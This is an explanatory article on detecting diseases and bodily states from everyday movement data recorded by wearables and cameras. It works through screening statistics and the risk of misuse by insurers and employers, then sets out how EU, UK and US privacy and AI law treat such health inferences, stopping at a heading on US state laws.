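Depression is harder to detect from everyday movement than Parkinson's. Schalkamp and colleagues found that people moved less after a diagnosis of depression but not before one. StepFM's AUROC for depression was only 0.66. Ren and colleagues reached 0.80 with video silhouettes, but excluded everyone with an intermediate score.

Wu and colleagues also describe PAT, an earlier foundation model trained on wrist activity from a US national health survey. Its developers tested it on depression, sleep disorders and medication use. Detecting medication would be sensitive because the name of a psychiatric drug often suggests the diagnosis. But a drug and the illness it treats can both make someone less active, so a model might not be able to distinguish between them. When Wu and colleagues gave PAT step counts, which it was not designed for, it reached only 0.60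 for depression.

The evidence for dementia is weaker still. Schalkamp and colleagues found no drop in activity before diagnosis, and StepFM did no better on memory and cognitive problems than on depression. Some large studies address a different question. *Micro-bursts matter*, for example, used UK Biobank data to examine whether short bursts of vigorous activity are associated with later risk of dementia, depression and anxiety. Such an association could inform exercise advice even if it were too weak to identify who will become ill.

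Frailty and disability should be easier to detect, because difficulty with movement is part of the condition. Sensori's embeddings identified older English adults who had trouble walking 100 yards with an AUROC of 0.89. In the US cohort, the AUROC was 0.85 for trouble walking between rooms and 0.83 for trouble preparing meals. An insurer or employer might care more about what people can do than about their diagnosis.

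Tracking symptoms in a patient who has already been diagnosed is a different task from detecting a disease among smartwatch owners in general. *Longitudinal assessment of chorea in Huntington's disease using digital passive monitoring* drew on 1,113 participants in four studies, in which smartwatches recorded wrist movement during everyday life. Researchers who already know the diagnosis only have to measure the amount of chorea, the involuntary, jerky movement that Huntington's disease causes.

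### Drunkenness and pregnancy

A phone could also reveal a temporary state, such as drunkenness. The technology newsletter Stacey on IoT noted that the studies in Kröger and colleagues' review covered inferences about sobriety. Alcohol can make a person's walk unsteady within hours, and a phone that usually records the same person sober has a baseline for comparison, which should make drunkenness easier to recognise than a slow disease in a stranger. But an injured ankle or a moving train could also look like drunkenness in the data, and a test in which volunteers drink and then walk down a corridor would not show how often such mistakes happen.

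Pregnancy changes the body over months, so a watch can record many measurements for comparison. *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025), a study of foundation models trained on behavioural data from wearables, cites descriptive research from the Apple Women's Health Study on how sensor-based health measures change during and after pregnancy. An average change across many women does not show that a model can tell whether a particular woman is pregnant. The measures that change may also not be measures of movement, since watches record heart rate too.

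### When a pulse sensor does part of the work

Many watch studies combine movement with a pulse reading, so their results don't show what an app could learn from the accelerometer alone. For example, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes an Apple Watch system that used acceleration and an optical pulse sensor to detect tonic–clonic seizures, which cause loss of consciousness and violent jerking. The system detected all 19 seizures in hospital monitoring units and all 10 in daily life. However, only three people had seizures in daily life, and precision was 22% there, compared with 68% in hospital, presumably because the system mistook more ordinary movements for seizures.

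Adding sensors doesn't guarantee a useful result. *Patient-level evaluation of smartwatch-based pain and dehydration detection in nursing home residents* describes a study in Vienna in which 24 residents enrolled and 13 provided enough data. The researchers divided the smartwatch recordings into 1,414 two-hour periods and tested their models on residents who were not in the training data. For pain, the AUROC was 0.74 when they pooled the periods from all the residents, but averaged only 0.56 when they calculated it separately for each resident. A model can also raise the pooled figure by recognising which residents are in pain more often than others. To alert a nurse at the right moment, it has to distinguish a resident's painful hours from their other hours, which the models in this study could barely do. They detected dehydration no better than chance.

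## What happens when an imperfect health test is run on everyone?

Most of the people the test flags will be healthy, unless the condition is common or false alarms are very rare. If 0.5% of people have a disease, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, only 3.9% of the people it flags will have the disease. The result is useless as a diagnosis, but the people flagged are still nearly eight times as likely as average to have the disease, which could be enough for an insurer or employer to treat them worse. Repeating the test removes only some of the errors. False alarms are likely to be more common among people whose walking the sensors measure badly, such as those who use a walking frame.

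### What a flag means

A test's positive predictive value depends on the base rate, the test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly leaves alone). Suppose a company runs a gait test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 100,000 people, 0.5% of whom have the disease:

1. There are 500 ill people and 99,500 healthy ones.
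2. The test flags 80% of the ill people, which is 400.
3. It also flags 10% of the healthy people, which is 9,950.
4. Of the 10,350 people flagged, 400 are ill, or 3.9%.

The same steps work for any test:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

For a rare disease, specificity matters much more than sensitivity, because there are so many healthy people to misclassify. Catching all 500 ill people would raise the share of positive results that are correct to only 4.8%. Raising specificity to 99% would cut false alarms to 995 and raise that share to 28.7%.

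The Apple Watch's high blood pressure alert, which uses the pulse sensor, not movement, shows the effect of the base rate. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) gives the feature's sensitivity as 41.2% and its specificity as 92.3%, and describes an analysis that applied these figures to US survey data. Among people under 30, 14% have high blood pressure, and an alert raises the probability to 47%. Among people aged 60 or over, 45% have it, and an alert raises the probability to 81%. An older wearer who gets no alert still has a 34% chance of having it.

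### Why the same test looks better in a study

Patients are scarce, so researchers often recruit about as many healthy people as patients. One gait study in Yu and colleagues' review, for example, compared 27 carriers of a gene variant linked to Parkinson's with 24 people without it. When half the participants are ill, the same invented test has a positive predictive value of 88.9%.

The UK Biobank study of Parkinson's by Schalkamp and colleagues gives realistic base rates. It had 113 future cases, 153 diagnosed cases and 33,009 other people. The base rate is therefore 0.34% for future cases (113/33,122) and 0.46% for diagnosed cases (153/33,162). (The accepted manuscript appears to swap these two rates.) The table shows how a test with 80% sensitivity would perform at each base rate.

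| Who takes the test | Base rate | Predictive value at 90% specificity | Predictive value at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of patients and healthy people | 50% | 88.9% | 98.8% |
| UK Biobank, diagnosed cases | 0.46% | 3.6% | 27.1% |
| UK Biobank, future cases | 0.34% | 2.7% | 21.5% |

The average precision of Schalkamp and colleagues' models for future cases fell from 0.78 in the matched group to 0.07 in the population. The change in base rate alone would have produced a larger drop, since a threshold that gave 78% precision in the matched group would give about 1.2% in the population. The population models probably did better partly because they could use age and sex, which don't help when the healthy people are matched to the patients on both. Average precision also gives weight to the strictest thresholds, where precision tends to be highest.

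The scores from the population models are not probabilities, so the chance of Parkinson's at a score of 0.6 could be far from 60%. In training, the researchers penalised a missed patient more heavily than a false alarm, and the models overestimated how common the disease was.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change when a test is used on a different group of people. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that studies which recruit patients and healthy people separately tend to get "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review of 184 studies in which this design overestimated performance threefold, compared with recruiting a single group and then finding out who was ill. Severity also mattered in *Gait Disorder Assessment Based on a Large-Scale Clinical Trial* (2025), where a classifier recognised severe gait disorders more reliably than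 mild ones.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, agree that sensitivity typically falls when a test moves to a group where the disease is rarer, but they say that specificity typically rises. The two accounts are compatible because specificity depends on which people without the disease are tested. A test developed at a neurology clinic, where many people without the disease walk badly for other reasons, should raise fewer false alarms among the public than at the clinic, while one developed on fit volunteers should raise more among the public than among the volunteers.

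### How a poor diagnosis can still be used against people

A test with a positive predictive value of 3.9% can still hurt people, because an insurer only needs to know which group will cost more, not which people in it are ill.

In the example, 3.9% of flagged people are ill, which is 7.7 times the average rate. Of the 89,650 people not flagged, 100 (0.11%) are ill. Suppose each case costs an insurer £50,000. The expected cost is then £250 per person overall, but about £1,930 per flagged person and £56 per person not flagged. If the insurer refused to cover the flagged 10%, it would avoid 80% of the cases. If it instead charged each person the expected cost for their group, the 9,950 healthy people who were flagged would each pay about £1,680 more than under a single price.

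A rival insurer would need a better test to profitably offer these healthy customers a lower price, because it would have to tell them apart from the 400 people who are ill.

An employer with many applicants has even less reason to worry about false alarms. If it rejects a healthy person, it can hire someone else, and the rejected applicant suffers most of the harm. Medical screening programmes have to take false alarms more seriously because they are responsible for what happens after a positive result. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* points out that follow-up tests can harm people and use up clinic capacity.

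A flag that is often wrong can affect a person's price more than one that is usually right. The Apple Watch alert more than triples the estimated probability of high blood pressure for someone under 30, but doesn't quite double it for someone over 60.

None of this shows that insurers or employers use movement data in this way, and the example may exaggerate what they would gain. Schalkamp and colleagues' models probably owed part of their accuracy to age and sex, but an insurer usually knows a customer's age already, so it would gain only from what movement data adds. The example also assumes that the test works as well on customers as it did in development, and the same Parkinson's models did worse when Kahl and colleagues tried them on new patients.

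### Naming the wrong person

A phone or watch usually belongs to a known account holder, but a camera system has to identify the person it records. Suppose it identifies the right person 77% of the time, about the same as the best silhouette-only result on Gait3D, and that its identification errors are independent of its health errors. Of the 10,350 flags in the example, 400 are for people who are ill, and the system identifies 308 of those people correctly. Only 3.0% of all flags therefore correctly indicate illness and go on the right person's record. About 2,380 flags go on the record of someone who wasn't in the footage.

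Errors in identifying people and in judging their health are probably not independent, however, because illness can change how someone walks, perhaps years before a diagnosis, as Pelicioni and colleagues' Parkinson's data suggest. A system that stored someone's walk before such changes began might no longer recognise them. If it named only half of the ill people correctly, the share of flags that were right about both identity and health would fall to 1.9%. A distinctive limp already present in the stored recording could instead make an ill person easier to recognise. If the system named 95% of ill people correctly, the share would be 3.7%.

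Poor footage can also cause both errors at once, since a dark corridor or a long coat hides movements that both models use. A wrong match is likely to be with someone of similar build and posture, so if the system attaches one pensioner's result to another, the mistake may look plausible to anyone who checks it.

### What repeating the test can fix

A second test helps if the first error was random. A heavy bag might cause a false alarm on Monday but not on Friday. Suppose the company flags only people who fail two tests, and the tests' errors are independent. Sensitivity falls to 64% (0.8 × 0.8), but specificity rises to 99%, so the positive predictive value rises from 3.9% to 24.3%. Requiring three failures raises it to 72%, but the company would miss almost half of the ill people.

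The result depends on how the company combines the tests. If it flagged everyone who failed at least one of ten tests, it would flag 65% of healthy people.

Occasional false alarms add up quickly when a test is repeated. Kakei, Senoo and colleagues (2026, *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts*) asked people aged 60 or over with high blood pressure to record their heart rhythm on a home monitor every morning and evening for three months. Of 3,820 people, 1,700 received at least one alert for possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Cardiologists who reviewed the recordings confirmed it in 220 of them (12.9%). This means that 41% of the 3,600 participants without a confirmed case had at least one alert. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per recording would produce that result over 180 recordings. Frequent checks are still useful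 because atrial fibrillation can come and go, so a single recording may miss it.

Repeating the test can't remove errors that have a lasting cause. Suppose half of the 9,950 healthy people flagged have a stiff knee or something similar, and fail the test every time. Even if further tests cleared all the other healthy people and found all 500 ill people, 4,975 healthy people would still be on the list, and the positive predictive value would be 9.1%. Repetition also doesn't help if the model has learned the wrong cue, such as the corridor where researchers filmed the patients.

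### Comparing people with their own past

Comparing people with their own earlier recordings can make a small decline easier to see, because it removes lasting differences between them, such as a long-standing stiff knee.

Suppose maximum walking speed varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 cm/s, roughly as in Pelicioni and colleagues' data. Suppose also that one person's weekly figure varies randomly by 3 cm/s, and that a disease slows people by 5 cm/s. The last two numbers are invented. The table uses the same conversion from Cohen's d to AUROC as for the Parkinson's data.

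| Compared with | Spread | Cohen's d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 8 cm/s | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| The same person in one earlier week | 4.2 cm/s (3 × √2) | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| The same person's long-term average | about 3 cm/s | 1.67 | 0.88 |

The advantage shrinks if a person's speed varies more from week to week, and there is little direct evidence of how large it is in practice. Such a comparison requires movement signatures that stay stable across visits, as they did in Gabet and colleagues' study. The UK Biobank studies have only one week of data per person, so they can't test this. Their indirect evidence is mixed. Daily steps were lower in groups closer to a Parkinson's diagnosis, but Schalkamp and colleagues found no clear relationship between future patients' average activity and the time until their diagnosis.

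Even a real change doesn't show what caused it. People walk differently after a sprained ankle, and they may walk less after retiring or having a baby. Moving a phone from a pocket to a bag changes the recording even if the person walks the same way. A company that checks everyone for changes every week is still testing a whole population, so false alarms will accumulate as they did with the heart monitor. Camera systems also have to recognise people correctly over months, because if one mistakes Ben for Anna, his slower walk will look like a sudden decline in hers.

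### Whose movements do these systems misread?

Walking aids can cause large errors in watch data. In *Why your smartwatch may be misleading your doctor*, Özel, Yakşi and colleagues (2026) compared an Apple Watch's step counts with a physiotherapist's for 42 adults aged 51 to 80. The watch was within 2% on average when people walked normally. It missed 9.5% of steps when they used a forearm crutch and 36.4% when they pushed a rolling walker, probably because their hands hardly swung. It also missed 16.3% of steps on a treadmill at a very slow 1.6 km/h. All the participants could walk independently, so the errors might differ for people who need a walker every day.

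A watch's error in counting steps could be mistaken for a sign of disease. Suppose a healthy person who uses a walker took 6,370 steps a day, the average for UK Biobank participants without a Parkinson's diagnosis. If the watch missed 36.4% of those steps, it would record about 4,050, almost exactly the average for participants within 40 months of a diagnosis.

Other devices have similar problems with slow walkers. *Wearable technology for mobility measurement in orthopedics and traumatology* found that wrist-worn devices often recorded no steps for slow-walking patients. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Reliability of Real-World Digital Mobility Outcomes* cites earlier results from a research sensor worn on the lower back, whose walking speed estimates were off by an average of 10% in people who had broken a hip.

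Models can also be less accurate for groups with few people in the training data. *Accessible, At-Home Detection of Parkinson's Disease via Multi-task Video Analysis* (2024) tested a home-video system that made more errors for people aged 30 to 50 and over 80, probably because 77% of the people in the dataset were between 50 and 80. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but only 18 people in the test group were non-white, too few to rule out a large difference. Older people do not always fare worst, since the classifier in *Gait Disorder Assessment Based on a Large-Scale Clinical Trial* was least accurate for the middle-aged.

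Several of the main health datasets have similar gaps. Gabet and colleagues' participants were predominantly Ashkenazi Jewish, while UK Biobank and the British cohort that Kahl and colleagues used were mostly White. Only about 6% of people invited to join UK Biobank did, and Pelicioni and colleagues note that its volunteers tend to be healthier than average. Their analysis also didn't account for walking aids.

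The harm from an error depends on whether it is a missed illness or a false alarm, and on who uses the result. If a model misses illness in a group it was not trained on, people in that group may lose an early warning, but they also avoid an insurer's surcharge. A false alarm exposes a healthy person to that surcharge. Suppose the invented test wrongly flags 30% of healthy people who use walkers, compared with 10% of other healthy people. Healthy walker users would then be three times as likely to pay more. If 0.5% of walker users had the disease, only 1.3% of those flagged would be ill. This problem could easily be missed in an overall accuracy figure, because if 2% of the population used walkers, the overall false-alarm rate would rise only from 10% to 10.4%.

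## How do European and British law treat health inferred from movement?

A score suggesting that an identifiable person has a disease counts as health data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. This holds even if the score is wrong or software produced it from security footage. The GDPR bans the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and Britain kept almost the same rule after leaving the EU. Ordinary footage of someone walking is harder to classify. Three rulings by the EU's highest court suggest that data can be sensitive merely because someone could deduce an illness from it, while guidance from European regulators treats video as sensitive only once someone uses it to deduce illness. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer race or religion from people's bodies, but not those that infer illness.

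### One recording at three stages

Suppose a shopping centre films Anna walking. The footage is personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, so the GDPR applies even if nobody at the centre knows her name. The centre needs a lawful basis for filming, usually its "legitimate interest" in preventing theft, and must tell visitors about the cameras.

Article 9 sets stricter rules for special category data, which includes health data and biometric data used to identify someone. Article 4 defines both terms:

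- **Biometric data**, in Article 4(14), is personal data "resulting from specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person.
- **Data concerning health**, in Article 4(15), is personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that "reveal information about his or her health status". The GDPR's preamble adds that this includes disability and the risk of disease, whatever the source of the information.

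The raw footage of Anna becomes biometric data only when software measures her walk and turns it into an embedding that can single her out. Lawyers usually call the stored embedding a template. Article 9 applies if the centre uses the template to identify her.

That purpose matters, according to Guidelines 3/2019 on video devices from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. A shop that only estimates customers' age and sex to choose an advertisement, without creating templates to identify them, falls outside Article 9, but one that stores templates to recognise returning customers falls within it, even if it never learns their names. The same reasoning would cover a Wi-Fi system that followed an unnamed visitor around a lobby.

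The GDPR's definition of biometric data sets no minimum accuracy. The Wi-Fi methods that Todt and colleagues tested worked within one visit but not months later, so a template might "allow" identification at first but not later. The researchers also use "biometric data" for any information about a person's body or behaviour, so a dataset can be biometric in their sense without meeting the GDPR's definition.

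At the third stage, a model assigns Anna a score that suggests Parkinson's disease. The score is health data even though the camera is not a medical device and no doctor was involved.

| What the centre holds | Biometric data under the GDPR? | Does Article 9 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Footage of Anna walking | No | Disputed, if her walk shows signs of illness |
| A template used to recognise her | Yes | Yes |
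| A template used only to estimate her age | Yes, if it could identify her | Not on that ground |
| A disease score linked to her | Not necessarily | Yes, as health data |
| A daily count of visitors who limp | No | No, if nobody can trace it to individuals |

The last row describes only the stored count. The system still has to analyse each visitor's walk to produce the count, and the GDPR applies to that analysis.

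### The ban and its exceptions

The ban in *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* does not apply if the person has given explicit consent for a specified purpose. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists the other exceptions, which cover employment and social security obligations, vital interests, some non-profit activities, data that people have manifestly made public, legal claims, substantial public interest, health or social care, public health, and research, statistics and archives.

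Consent rarely works for a camera in a public place. To find the visitors who agreed to gait recognition, the system has to analyse everyone who walks past, including those who did not. In 2021 Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over a facial-recognition system that scanned every customer, including children, to find the few people whom courts had banned from its shops. A gait system searching for the same people would also have to scan every customer.

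Under the Board's guidelines, a company cannot claim that people make their gait public whenever they walk down a street, because entering a camera's field of view does not show that someone intends to publish sensitive information about themselves.

Several of the other exceptions depend on a specific law, so an employer can't invoke "substantial public interest" just because it wants to detect ill workers early. The health-care exception is mainly for professionals with a duty of secrecy. According to the GDPR's preamble, processing health data for public health should not lead employers, insurers or banks to use it for other purposes.

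Besides meeting an exception, the shopping centre needs a lawful basis under Article 6 and must respect purpose limitation, which restricts reusing data for purposes incompatible with the original one. Searching last year's anti-theft footage for signs of Parkinson's would be hard to reconcile with that rule, whether or not the footage was special category data when the camera recorded it.

On phones, the EU's ePrivacy Directive also generally requires consent before an app reads information from the device, unless the app needs it to provide a service the user has requested. That exemption covers a game that uses the accelerometer for steering while someone plays, but it would not cover the same game collecting a week of walking data for a health model.

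### Can a walk be sensitive before anyone analyses it?

The three court rulings pull the answer towards yes, although none of them concerned video or movement.

The first, C-184/20 (2022), concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of an organisation that received public money to declare his private interests. A state ethics commission published such declarations online. A declaration could name the person's partner, and so indirectly disclose their sexual orientation. The Court of Justice held that information is special category data if it can reveal a sensitive trait through "comparison or deduction".

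In C-252/21 (2023), the Court considered how Meta, Facebook's owner, collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps. Some of those visits could reveal sensitive information. The Court held that the ban applies if the processing can reveal such information, even if the information is wrong or the company doesn't want to learn it. It also held that the ban covers the whole set of data if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection.

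The third ruling, C-21/23 (2024), is known as *Lindenapotheke*, after a German pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court decided that customers' names, delivery addresses and order details were health data. A buyer might have ordered the medicine for somebody else, but the Court required only a certain degree of probability that it was for the buyer. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar had advised the Court to decide the opposite, because he thought such orders supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about anyone's health.

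Under the ruling on Meta, the GDPR also protects healthy people whom a gait test wrongly flags, even though the health information on record about them is false.

Under the Board's video guidelines, however, video of a person using a wheelchair or wearing glasses is not in itself special category data. Article 9 applies if someone processes the video to deduce sensitive information, or if a hospital installs a camera to monitor a patient's condition.

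This example is hard to reconcile with the rulings. A video of someone in a wheelchair usually reveals more about that person's health than an order for hay fever tablets does about the buyer's. The guidelines also rely on the purpose of the processing, which the Court treated as irrelevant in the Meta case. The Board adopted the final guidelines in January 2020, before all three rulings, and they do not bind the courts.

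A strong practical argument supports the Board's position. Almost every street camera records someone with a limp. If that made the footage health data, the camera's owner would need an Article 9 exception, and the Court's rule on mixed data could extend Article 9's ban to the entire recording. Much ordinary CCTV would become unlawful, which the legislators probably didn't intend. The GDPR's preamble also supports the Board by analogy, since it treats photographs as biometric data only when someone uses specific technical means to identify or authenticate a person.

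The argument for the broader reading is that protection may come too late if it begins only when a company infers someone's health. People can't tell when a company runs a disease model on stored footage, and the company may have sold a copy by then. Models also improve, so a recording that reveals little in 2026 might reveal a good deal in 2030, long after its owner decided that it needed no special protection.

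A court could take a middle position by asking how easily the holder of the data could infer the sensitive information. Anyone can understand what a partner's name or a medicine suggests, but detecting scoliosis from a silhouette takes a trained model and labelled recordings of patients, and the result is often wrong. On this view, footage of an obvious limp would be more sensitive than a week of accelerometer data that no ordinary person could interpret. The same recording might be ordinary data for a game developer and health data for a company that owns a Parkinson's model. The drawback is that the legal status of old recordings would change as such models became cheaper and more common.

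The disease score is health data under all of these readings. They differ in how strictly the law controls the collection, storage and sale of recordings that nobody has yet analysed.

### Britain's version

The UK version of *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* lists the same categories as the EU's. The official text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* includes changes to the article known to be in force by 8 August 2026. British courts may consider the three EU rulings but do not have to follow them, because the rulings came after the UK's transition out of the EU ended in December 2020.

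The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a position between the Court's and the Board's. Under its guidance, whether an inference counts as special category data depends on how certain it is and whether the organisation is making it deliberately. A possibility or an educated guess doesn't count unless the organisation sets out to infer a sensitive trait or to treat someone differently because of it.

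Under that test, a shop that stores footage of a customer who walks slowly probably holds ordinary personal data. An insurer that gives the same customer a "frailty score" holds special category data, however inaccurate the score, because it infers health on purpose. The hardest case is an organisation that could infer health fairly reliably but does not intend to, such as a company whose app has collected years of detailed walking data.

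Under the ICO's guidance on biometric data, as under EU law, a template becomes special category biometric data when an organisation uses it to identify someone uniquely. Data outside that category can still be special category data if it reveals something about health.

In October 2022 the ICO warned organisations that it considered "emotion analysis" technologies, including gait analysis, immature and potentially discriminatory. Its best-known order on workplace biometrics came in February 2024, when it told Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. The ICO found that the employer had not shown why it needed biometrics when less intrusive methods, such as ID cards, were available. An employer that used gait recognition to record attendance would likewise have to show why it needed it.

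The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR but kept health and biometric data among the special categories in Article 9. The Act gives organisations more freedom to make significant decisions without human involvement, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that rely on special category data. Whether an insurer could let software reject a customer therefore partly depends on whether an inferred frailty score counts as such data. The Act also lets ministers add new special categories by regulation, and they could do so for movement data if it turned out to need explicit protection.

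In September 2026 Scotland's biometrics commissioner called for a new public surveillance strategy. Liang (2026) reports in *Scotland’s biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy* that AI analytics and live facial recognition have outgrown the country's 2011 CCTV framework.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act regulates systems according to their use and applies alongside the GDPR. Its definition of biometric data is broader than the GDPR's because it doesn't require that the data allow unique identification. Joint angles extracted from a walk could therefore be biometric data under the AI Act even if nobody could use them to recognise the walker. The Act's preamble lists gait and posture among the features that systems can use to identify people.

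Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to categorise individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list resembles the one in Article 9 of the GDPR but omits health and disability. The ban would therefore cover a shop that used gait to guess customers' religion, but not one that used it to guess whether they had Parkinson's. The second shop would still need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR and would struggle to find one.

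Some health inferences should instead fall under Annex III, the Act's list of "high-risk" uses. These are legal, but the developer must manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and provide for human oversight. Three entries are especially relevant:

- Remote biometric identification means recognising people, typically at a distance, without their active involvement. The entry covers gait recognition in a shopping centre but not a phone that checks whether its owner is carrying it. Separate restrictions apply to live identification by police.
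- Biometric categorisation is high-risk if it infers "sensitive or protected" attributes. The Act's preamble links these to the categories in Article 9 of the GDPR, so health should be included.
- Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance are high-risk whatever data the system uses. An insurer could not avoid this entry by using step counts instead of video.

Article 5(1)(f) bans inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. However, the preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the meaning of "emotion", and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

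An employer could therefore use a camera to detect that a warehouse worker was limping in pain without breaking the emotion ban, but not to detect that the worker was angry. Excluding pain from the ban may help prevent accidents, but it is hard to justify on privacy grounds, since pain may reveal more about a worker's health than anger does. The finding that a worker was in pain would still be health data under the GDPR, and a system that monitored workers' behaviour or performance could still be high-risk under the Act's employment entry.

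Depression is hard to classify under this distinction because it is an illness that affects mood. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices suggest that the emotion ban covers it, since they state that the medical exception does not allow systems for detecting depression or burnout at work. An employer might therefore be banned from using a gait model to detect depression but allowed to use one to detect back pain, subject to regulation.

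The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, but most high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), the first part of the EU's "digital omnibus" to be adopted, amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start of the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have a separate deadline. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

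The amendment did not add health to the list in Article 5(1)(g). Its two new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

One change in the amendment could help people when models misclassify their movements. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use special category data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI. A company could then record which test participants use walking frames, if strictly necessary to check whether its model raised more false alarms for them than for others.

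### What the omnibus would change in the GDPR

The GDPR part of the omnibus is still a proposal, so the GDPR's definition of personal data and Article 9 remain unchanged in December 2026. The EU's member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament should reach its own position in February 2027. Negotiations can start only then.

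The Commission had wanted to narrow that definition. Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that information would have been personal only for a holder that could identify the individual by means reasonably available to it. Suppose a research firm holds nameless headset recordings and has nothing to compare them with. Under the proposal, the GDPR would not have applied to that firm, even if a games company could match the recordings to its players. The games company would have had to comply once it received them.

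This test could be difficult to apply to motion data. Anyone can download the Beat Saber recordings on BeatLeader and look for a match, so it is debatable whether the research firm lacks the means to identify anyone, and the answer might depend on whether its patients play the game.

Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Member states rejected the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that their position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes or otherwise making data harder to link to a person). A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adds that impersonal data may become personal for both sender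 and recipient when the recipient has the means to identify people. Under that approach, the research firm would have to consider whether the games company could identify people from its recordings.

The proposal would also add two exceptions to Article 9. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that member states accepted both but added safeguards.

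The first exception covers sensitive data that remains in an AI system by accident. The June draft limits it to developers who did not intend to process such data and took steps to keep it out. They must remove any they find. If removal is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, they must stop the system from disclosing the data or using it to infer anything. A company that trained a people-counting model on footage containing a few visible disabilities might qualify, but one that trained a model to detect those disabilities would not, because it needs the sensitive data for its purpose. The exception also excludes sensitive data that a system acquires directly while in use. It would therefore not legalise incidental health inference.

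The second exception is for verification, which compares someone's biometric data with a single stored template to confirm a claimed identity. Under the June draft, the person must have sole control of the data, for example because the template stays on their device. A phone that locks itself when it detects a stranger's walk might meet that condition, but a shop camera would not, because it searches a database to find out who someone is.

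Privacy campaigners and supporters of reform disagree about how much the exceptions would matter. noyb's *AI* (2026) says the member states' position creates "massive loopholes for AI". Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) predicts that regulators who have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" will interpret any new exemptions just as narrowly. For gait, much would depend on how regulators judged a developer's intentions, because an embedding trained only to recognise people can also carry signs of illness, and its developer could truthfully deny having looked for them.

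## How does United States law treat health inferred from movement?

The United States has no general federal law on health data, so the rules depend on who holds the data and in which state. The main federal health privacy law binds health providers, health plans and their contractors, but not most apps or shops. Washington State requires a company to get a person's signed authorisation before it sells information about an illness inferred from their walk. Illinois's biometric law, the best known in the country, doesn't cover gait. Disability law limits how employers can use such inferences. Health insurers mostly can't use them to set prices, but life, disability and long-term care insurers often can.

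### The same steps in a clinic and in an app

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies only to certain organisations, so it doesn't protect all health information. Suppose Anna's physiotherapist gives her a step counter after a hip operation. HIPAA protects the clinic's record of her steps, and the clinic generally needs her written authorisation to sell it. A company that analyses the record for the clinic must follow similar rules. If a fitness app that Anna downloaded herself counts the same steps, HIPAA normally doesn't apply, even if the app calculates her risk of falling.

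So if Anna emails the app's record to her physiotherapist, HIPAA protects the clinic's copy but not the app's. The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) opens with a finding that residents expect HIPAA to protect their health data, although HIPAA doesn't cover what many apps and websites collect. The GDPR, by contrast, applies to health data held by companies of any kind.

HIPAA protects workers' data from a workplace wellness programme if the employer offers the programme through the company health plan, but usually doesn't if the employer runs it separately.

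HIPAA also stops applying once a clinic has de-identified its records, for example by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and biometric identifiers. Na and colleagues re-identified people by combining activity data with six personal facts, none of which is on HIPAA's list, at least for people under 90. The list ends with a catch-all for unique characteristics, which might include a distinctive activity pattern. HIPAA also still applies if the clinic actually knows that someone could identify patients from the remaining data, but a clinic unaware of such studies might not know this.

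### What the state laws cover

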